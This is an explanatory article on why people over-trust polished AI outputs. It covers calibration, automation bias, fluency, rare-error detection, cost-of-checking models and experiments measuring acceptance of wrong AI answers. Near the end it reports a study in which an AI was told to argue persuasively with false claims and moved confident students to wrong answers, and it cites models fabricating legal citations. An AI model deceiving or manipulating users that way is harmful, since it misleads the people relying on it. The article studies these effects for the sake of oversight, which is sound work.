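# Over-trust in impressive AI outputs, and what it means for releasing AI systems

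## What does it mean to trust an AI output too much?

Over-trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the habit of accepting what an AI system produces more readily than its accuracy justifies. The subject comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where the early cases concerned autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial control rooms. It has concerned a much wider public since about 2022, when large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a request, became a consumer product. Such a model can produce a legal brief, a medical opinion or a piece of software within minutes. The reader has to decide whether to use the result, which usually looks finished and is often right, but tends to look just as finished when it is wrong.

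### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, people use "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour, but researchers call the behaviour reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on is relying on it, as is a programmer who pastes in an AI's code. On Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand.

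People can also rely on an AI system without trusting it much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload, so someone with real doubts about a chatbot may still send its draft when a deadline is ten minutes away. A survey of how much people trust AI is therefore a poor guide to how often they act on its mistakes.

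Lee and See use the word *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Both cause problems. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

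The matching terms for behaviour are *over-reliance*, accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance*, rejecting one that is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation in general, and traced much of the disuse to false alarms. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance more widely, to include giving a system a task it should not have at all. That worry is reasonable, but such cases are harder to count than wrong answers that people accept, because someone must first settle which tasks a system should not have.

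### The four cases

An output is right or wrong, and a person accepts it or rejects it. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user accepts 88 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | The answer is right (90) | The answer is wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | 88 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (over-reliance) |
| **User rejects** | 2 (under-reliance) | 2 (appropriate rejection) |

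This user makes 90 appropriate decisions out of 100 and rejects only 2 of the 90 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of about 2%. But the user also accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Because wrong answers are rare here, a person can accept most of them and still get a high overall score.

A user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also have made 90 appropriate decisions. Our discerning user rejected two wrong answers and two right ones, so the gains and losses cancel. The discerning user still did better than chance, since rejecting four answers at random would catch 0.4 wrong ones on average. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer can injure a patient and a needless rejection takes five minutes to sort out, catching two wrong answers is well worth two needless rejections.

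A person can also reduce the over-reliance rate to zero by rejecting every output, but then the under-reliance rate is 100% and the system is useless. So studies should report the two rates separately. Ibrahim and colleagues find that researchers often do this, but that some studies add the rates together or take their ratio, and others measure only whether a person does better with the AI than alone. In the example above, any such combined figure would hide the 80%.

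The rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, so it does not measure harm. The number of errors that get through depends on how often the system errs as well as on how much and how well people check. If the system improved to 99 right answers in 100 and the user still accepted 80% of the wrong ones, fewer than one error per hundred questions would get through, compared with eight before. With only ten wrong answers, catching one more lowers the rate by ten percentage points, so experimenters plant known mistakes, or *seeded errors*, among the outputs to have enough wrong answers to count.

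Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of reliance, because the user may have thought the same thing all along. One remedy is to have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and count how many switch. For numerical estimates, a finer measure is the *weight of advice*. If someone guesses 100, the AI's figure is 200 and the person settles on 150, they have moved half the distance and the weight is 0.5. Even these measures record only the answers people gave. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome measures cannot separate active, reasoned reliance from blind compliance. The 88 right answers in the table might come from a user who looked up all of them or none.

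Long text is even harder to classify under this scheme. A user may keep a chatbot's outline, correct one date, reject a paragraph and absorb the framing of the whole without noticing, which doesn't clearly fit any one cell of the table. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such cases by whether the person reached their goal, so over-reliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the desired result. This definition covers more cases but is less precise about what went wrong, because people can follow good advice and fail for other reasons. The four cases still work better for questions with a definite answer.

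### Automation bias, fluency and provenance

Over-reliance is a count of what happened, and one explanation of it is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the two kinds of error this causes in clinical work. A psychologist makes an error of commission by following wrong AI advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. The four-case table doesn't cover these omissions, because there was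 no output to accept.

Not every accepted error involves bias. A traveller who cannot read Hungarian and acts on a bad translation of a Hungarian sign has over-relied, in the table's sense, but has not ignored any evidence, because none was available. When bias is involved, it may be a mental shortcut or it may come from too much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an account of each kind. The difference matters in practice, since a warning that lowers trust does not give more time to someone who takes a shortcut because they are rushed.

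Two properties of the output also matter. *Fluency* is how smooth, well-formed and finished the output looks, regardless of whether it is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability, and that citations, structure and an assertive tone make this worse by imitating expert writing. *Provenance* is where an output came from: its sources, the steps that produced it, and who or what made it. In one incident they recount, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. A citation is a statement of provenance, and a reader can check it without being able to judge the legal argument. Provenance does not establish correctness, because a real case may be irrelevant to the argument and a true sentence may have no source.

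### Where the evaluation gap opens

An *evaluation gap* is the difference between what someone has tested or checked and what people rely on. A user can create one by acting on an output without checking it, and a developer can create one earlier by releasing a system without testing what its users will depend on.

The worked example contains both. The user accepted eight of the ten wrong answers, or 80%. The developer may have tested the system on the same 100 questions and recorded an accuracy of 90%. That figure is correct, but the more worrying 80% can only be found by a test that includes a user. The developer may also have chosen the wrong questions, since a score on factual questions is weak evidence for a product that people go on to consult about their marriages.

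Users can easily assume that a product on sale has been tested, while developers assume that users will check its outputs. Parasuraman and Riley used the term automation *abuse* for the designer's part in this problem, in which designers automate a function, and managers install it, without due regard for how it affects human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

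### Some history: ELIZA, control rooms, machine translation

The systems in this part are far weaker than current AI, or are not AI at all. They are relevant because people had the same difficulty with each of them.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program for typed conversation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains its simple method. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. It could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, regardless of their meaning. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or reused something from earlier. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a psychiatrist hears about a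 boat trip and says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist is ignorant about boats. Users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for experiments on how people interpret and misinterpret machines, not as a chatbot. He left an outline of such experiments but never turned it into a paper. He reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that no human was typing the replies. This is not strictly over-reliance, since ELIZA's replies contained hardly any claims that could be wrong, but it shows how readily people read understanding into well-formed sentences.

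Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the checking problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching the machine in case it fails. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor a system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

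Bainbridge pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are good. She called this "an impossible task". Meanwhile, the operator's skills decay from lack of use, so the person who must step in during an emergency is out of practice. She concluded that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways.

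Not all of this applies to a person reading a chatbot's answer. Her operators had to judge a process in real time, while a reader can stop, reread and look things up, and some answers are much easier to check than to produce. The requirement that failures be obvious does apply very well, and errors in fluent text are hard to notice.

Machine translation researchers graded translations for fluency, how naturally the sentence reads, and for adequacy, how well it conveys the meaning of the original. When translation moved to neural networks in the later 2010s, fluency rose consistently, but on unfamiliar material the new systems could produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Someone who does not know the source language can judge only the fluency. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

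Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how machine translation errors affect trust. Their 89 participants each read five machine translations of news passages, rating their trust after each one and then seeing a human translation of the same passage. The groups differed only in the fourth machine translation, which was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong in meaning for the third. The clumsy version cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading version lowered trust by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the group that saw no error. Even after reading the human translation, participants did not mark down the misleading one.

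This pilot study used one passage of each kind, with nothing at stake for the readers, and measured trust rather than reliance. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers had noticed that the misleading passage contradicted the human version. The clumsy passage was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, so some of the lost trust was deserved. The small loss of trust after the misleading passage is harder to explain away.

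The same paper also describes the developer's side of the gap. Martindale and Carpuat wrote that translation testing had neglected trust. In the field's main annual competition, judges graded isolated segments, usually single sentences, and for years they had a human reference translation to compare them with, whereas a user has a whole document and no reference. Misleading segments were rare, 434 out of 43,911 in the 2016 competition, or about 1%, but their rarity creates another problem. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) warns that reports of excellent performance may persuade developers that there is little need to alert users to the remaining errors. It adds that quality is much lower for languages with little training data, and that users who switch to one of these from a well-served language may trust the translations just as much as before.

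## Why is good-looking output checked less?

People who ask an AI system for a finished product seem to question it less than people who only discuss something with it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. ("Fluency" here means the user's skill with AI.) An automated classifier marked which of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact, appeared in each conversation. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares these with the other 8,621.

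| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

In the artifact conversations, users put more work into instructions and refinement but less into judging and questioning the result. This is odd because, in the sample as a whole, people who kept refining an answer were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who did not.

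Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less in the layout of an app than in a legal analysis. Or users may check the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. This last explanation is quite plausible for code, since running the program is usually a better test than asking Claude to explain itself.

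The data are correlational, so they cannot show why good-looking output is checked less. The users were probably more comfortable with AI than most people, and the sample left out anyone who accepted the first answer and ended the conversation. Anthropic also didn't measure whether the outputs were wrong, so less checking does not necessarily mean over-reliance. Experiments give a better idea of what might cause the drop in checking.

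### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

An old idea in psychology is that people believe a statement partly because it is easy to read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some in colours that stood out against a white background and some in paler ones. The students judged the more visible statements true more often, but the effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, and may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025), Aktepe and Heck ran two online experiments that also varied colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often.

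Colour contrast is a poor substitute for good prose, so studies of AI text are more relevant. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited abstracts of scientific papers were more confident in their edits when an AI had written the original, and how readable they found the abstract explained most of the difference. That confidence did no visible harm, because reviewers were about as likely to accept the edited abstracts whether a human or an AI had written the first version.

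Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some were accurate. The researchers had invented others, including one about silk under a fictional "Hua Dynasty", and matched them to the accurate ones in length and tone. Without labels, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the accurate texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

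This experiment is weaker evidence about fluency than it looks. It shows that non-experts could not spot a well-made fabrication by reading it, but every summary was fluent, so it can't show that good prose made them believe it. The unlabelled accurate text was also always about quantum computing, while the unlabelled fabrications were about silk or matcha. If people find claims about quantum computing harder to believe than claims about matcha, that alone could have hidden a real ability to tell true from false.

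Clear presentation can also help people find mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users looked for flaws in an AI's data analyses. One analysis was supposed to find the best price within a range but tried only a single price. When the AI's answer was clearly formatted and set out its steps, 8 of 9 people noticed the flaw, compared with 5 of 10 in an earlier round without this format. The groups were tiny, and formatting made a substantial difference only for this fairly obvious flaw. Still, the result suggests that a tidy layout can help people check the work when it shows the steps.

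### Polish as a sign of care

Readers may also care about polish because it used to be evidence of the writer's effort. Zhang and colleagues borrow this argument from economics. Writing well once took education and editing, so someone who handed in a polished report had probably put some work into it. Polish was a *costly signal*, one that is informative because it is hard to fake. Language models now let people produce polished writing with almost no effort.

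Suppose that half of all reports come from careful writers, and that 90% of careful writers and 30% of careless ones produce polished prose. A reader who sees a polished report can then be 75% confident that a careful person wrote it. Now suppose everyone gets a language model, and the shares rise to 95% and 90%. The reader can then be only 51% confident. A reader who still checks polished reports less will be making a mistake, although the habit was sensible when they learned it.

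AI assistance is already common in some kinds of writing. According to *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of corporate press releases showed signs of it by late 2024. The figure for Reddit posts was under 3%, so how much a reader can still infer from polish depends on where the text appears.

People seem slow to adjust. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI. They found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was the human's. Those who got feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption. But if careful and careless writers hand in equally polished text, practice can't teach readers to judge care by polish, so they have to look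 at something else, such as the sources.

With a chatbot the problem is sharper, because the same program writes the right answers and the wrong ones, and both come out polished.

### Trust learned from a run of correct answers

Experience with an AI system could lead users to stop checking its output, even if they ignored how it looked. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Some of those who didn't check said the answers were usually right, and others said they had checked at first but came to trust the system. The 75% could well be too high, because people may overreport a habit they think they ought to have.

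*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions but missed some. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system had become substantially worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

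So a steady system makes people inattentive only when they also have something else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, likewise finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, and adds that simple practice does not cure it. Most people who use a chatbot at work have other tasks to attend to, which is often why they use it.

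The word "complacency" is debatable, since a busy person has to look away from something. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes how an ideal operator would divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind. The ideal operator looks at the automated task equally often however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation fell short of this standard but moved closer to it over time, which would be unexpected if they were simply getting lazier.

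Some evidence suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and recorded which web pages they opened. Some participants checked every time and others never did, and their existing trust in chatbots predicted this better than the properties of the answer did. This counts somewhat against the idea that good-looking answers stop people from checking. But the study deliberately gave all the answers a similar structure, so it could not show what people would have done with a rough-looking one. It did vary the tone, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis. Style can therefore affect what people accept, even if it has little effect on whether they check.

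### Rare errors are hard to find

Checking also works less well when there is little to find. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a dangerous item in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in a tenth of images or fewer.

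Someone can miss a target because they cannot tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference *sensitivity* and the amount of evidence a person requires the *criterion*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, making them readier to say that nothing was there, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true effect on the criterion is probably smaller, because smaller studies reported more extreme results, which often means that studies finding no effect went unpublished.

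Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

It is less clear how far this applies to reading. A baggage screener knows roughly what to look for and has seconds to find it, while someone reading an AI's report has more time but may not know what an error would look like. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and chatbot users seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses and people widen a category as its members become rarer, so a reader of mostly good drafts might start objecting to minor flaws. The fourfold figure should not be applied to chatbots,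 though people are probably less alert to one error in a hundred pages than to one on every page.

### How a better system can let more errors through

These effects matter most when a system improves. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *v* the share that people check, and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. Checks then catch a fraction *vd* of the wrong outputs, and the share of all outputs that are undetected errors is

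*p*(1 − *vd*).

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, so *d* = 0.9. The table shows an imaginary system going through two improvements, with users checking less after each one.

| System | Wrong (*p*) | Checked (*v*) | Errors caught per 100 outputs | Errors undetected per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 80% | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Improved | 8% | 20% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Very good | 2% | 0% | 0 | 2.0 |

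The improved system makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the early one, but more mistakes get through because users check its outputs only a quarter as often. This happens only if checking drops steeply. If users still checked more than a third of the improved system's outputs, fewer mistakes would get through than before. The effect can also disappear with further improvement, because once a system is wrong less than 5.6% of the time, fewer mistakes get through than with the early system, even if nobody checks its outputs.

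Users see only the caught errors, at least until an undetected mistake comes to light in some other way. That column falls from 14.4 to 1.4, so the system appears to be ten times as reliable as before, when it is really two and a half times as reliable. Users who learn from experience will then trust it more than they should, and their information about its reliability will get worse as they check less.

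The formula assumes that people check right and wrong outputs equally often. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which works well for absurd errors but badly for plausible ones. If users of the improved system checked 20% of outputs overall but only 5% of the wrong ones, undetected errors would rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but research on rare targets suggests that *d* may fall as errors become rarer.

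Finally, it gives the rate of errors let through, not the total. Someone who uses the very good system for three times as many tasks would let through 6 errors for every 5.6 they would let through with the early one.

### When skipping the check makes sense

Checking takes time, and people often use AI to save time. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* says that double-checking at work can use up the hours the tool saved.

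Someone who skips a check may therefore be making a reasonable decision. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. A check prevents an average loss of *pdL*, so it is worth doing only if

*pdL* > *c*.

If a check costs $5, an error costs $500 and *d* is again 0.9, checking is worthwhile when *p* is above 1.1%. This threshold depends heavily on how much an error costs. If an error costs only $5, a $5 check is never worthwhile, however bad the system is. Some people in the survey said they used AI only for entertainment and saw no need to verify anything, and by this rule they were right.

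But the person who decides whether to check is often not the person who pays for the mistake. For example, an employee may send out an AI-written letter that costs a customer money. If the employee bears only a tenth of the $500 loss, checking is worthwhile for them only when *p* is above 11%.

At error rates between 1.1% and 11%, a check is worth its cost to everyone taken together but not to the person who would have to do it. At an error rate of 8%, a $5 check prevents an average loss of $36, of which the user would have borne $3.60. A user who knows the error rate exactly and cares only about their own costs will skip the check, and other people will bear most of the loss. Even the very good system, which is wrong 2% of the time, would be worth checking at these stakes, because a check prevents an average loss of $9, though the user would have borne only 90 cents of it.

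Over-trust is partly a problem of who bears the loss when an output is wrong. Some users skip checks because they think the system is more accurate than it is, perhaps because its output looks so good. Accurate information about its error rate could change their minds. It wouldn't lead a user to check more if they already know the error rate but bear only a tenth of the loss. That user would need to bear more of the loss or have an easier way to check.

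Some evidence suggests that responsibility matters in practice. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they checked because they were responsible for the results or would look stupid if they were wrong. According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers left AI-generated content unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Neither source shows how much more people would check if they bore more of the loss.

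The rule also undervalues checking because it counts only the error that a check might catch. Users also learn about *p* by checking. Someone who never checks cannot find out that the system has become less reliable, for instance because they have moved from questions it handles well to a subject it handles badly. An occasional check can be worth making for that reason alone, even when the threshold does not justify any single check.

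## How often do people accept a wrong answer from an AI?

In experiments published in 2026, people accepted between 6% and 96% of an AI's wrong answers. They were most likely to accept a wrong answer when they were already unsure of the right one and the AI had been right before. Most results fall well inside that range. They are hard to compare because some researchers counted only the people who asked the AI for help and others counted everyone.

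### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three studies in which 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the obvious wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation.

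In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

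The 79.8% counts only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and people who already knew the answer had little reason to consult it. Out of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. Many of those 42 answers would probably have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot suggested the mistake people tend to make on their own. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned people to have access to the chatbot or not, so comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this problem. That comparison shows that access to the chatbot when it was wrong caused about 14 extra wrong answers per 100 puzzles.

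When the chatbot was right, people gave about 25 extra right answers. People with access to it did slightly better, solving about 51% of the puzzles instead of 46%, even though it was wrong about half the time. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, access would help whenever the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time, which current chatbots easily achieve on puzzles like these.

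More worryingly, participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, 11.7 points higher than participants without it, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. In Study 3, which asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three studies, when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it followed its answer 73.2% of the time, which counted as surrender. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Because the studies measured people's answers and not how closely they scrutinized the chatbot's, someone who read its explanation carefully and found it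 convincing would also count as having surrendered. People who followed wrong answers more often tended to trust AI more and to score lower on a short intelligence test, which fits the idea of weak scrutiny but doesn't prove it.

Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit.

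Study 3 tested whether people would be more careful if they had something to gain. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither payment nor feedback. They also followed right answers more often, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and weren't just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they had to solve without it. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show which helped.

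### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would rather give no answer at all, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five studies with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people seldom describe online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually make up an answer.

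In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers used wrong answers they had saved from the model. People then declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In Study 2, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

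Studies 2 to 4 also tested whether having money at stake would make people more careful. Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Study 2 showed them this rule only at the start, while Studies 3 and 4 repeated it with every question. Study 4 also showed the AI's answer automatically, so participants could not choose whether to consult it.

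| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know"** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

The AI had much the same effect in Study 4 as in the other studies. This answers one objection to the earlier results, which was that only people who already wanted help had asked for it.

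Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that the increase would be smaller when they had AI. None of the three studies supported this prediction. In Study 3, stakes added 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In relative terms, stakes had a larger effect on people with AI, who became four times as likely to say "I don't know". But they still said it far less often than people without AI, because so few of them had said it without stakes.

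Stakes had a larger effect on accuracy. In all three studies, they led people with AI to answer more questions correctly, although the AI's advice was no better. In Study 3, participants with stakes asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. Participants in Study 4 always saw the advice, so those with stakes must have ignored it more often. Stakes improved accuracy among people without AI only in Study 2, perhaps because they had no bad advice to ignore. The researchers had not planned these accuracy analyses, so the results are less certain than those for "I don't know".

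### Was it a mistake to follow the AI?

It makes sense to follow a tool that is usually right, even if it sometimes misleads you. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They never learned that they were using Step 3.5 Flash, which is a weak model. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to a good chatbot could reasonably have expected a good answer.

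When a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, it pays to answer if you are more than 50% sure. In Study 2, people with both AI and stakes had an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them were right to answer given what they believed, but what they believed was wrong. At the rates in the table, they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, roughly as much as the £0.30 they earned for taking part. People without AI would have lost about 8 cents. They also answered too often, attempting 79% of the questions with an average confidence of only 37.7.

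Ten cents is trivial compared with the harm a wrong medical decision can do, but it wasn't trivial compared with the pay for the study. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes, or a risk to someone's reputation, might have made more difference, and that nobody has tested whether people also stop answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. They probably would, because they would have even less reason to doubt the AI, but most of the answers they accepted would then be correct.

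Sensible trust doesn't fully explain these results, though. People with AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it, so some must have answered wrongly when they would have known or guessed the right answer on their own. Anyone who remembered the colour of the uniform had evidence that the AI was wrong.

### When people already know the answer

In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. An AI then advised them on five of the questions. The last of the five was always one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI recommended the wrong option. Of the students who discussed the question with the AI for up to five minutes, 42%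 switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the wrong option.

The researchers also varied the AI's record on the first four questions and whether students learned the correct answer after each one. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question after a conversation.

| | Learned the correct answers | Did not learn them |
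|---|---|---|
| **AI had been right four times** | 67% | 38% |
| **AI had been wrong four times** | 21% | 48% |

Students who did not learn the correct answers were not clearly more wary of an AI that had been wrong every time, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Students who did learn them became much more wary of that AI, but many also accepted a wrong answer from the good one. Only 6% of students accepted a fifth one-line message when they knew that the first four had been wrong, the lowest rate of any group.

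Students were far easier to mislead on questions they had been unsure about. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one of those they had felt least confident about. Of the students whose AI had been right four times, 96% accepted a wrong answer to that question, though there were only 24 students in this group.

These percentages may overstate how often people accept wrong answers from ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, human advisers who argued for a wrong answer persuaded people 33% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5. So perhaps half of the apparent over-trust in AI is ordinary willingness to be persuaded, though the human advisers also wrote much shorter messages.

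### What happens when people can look things up

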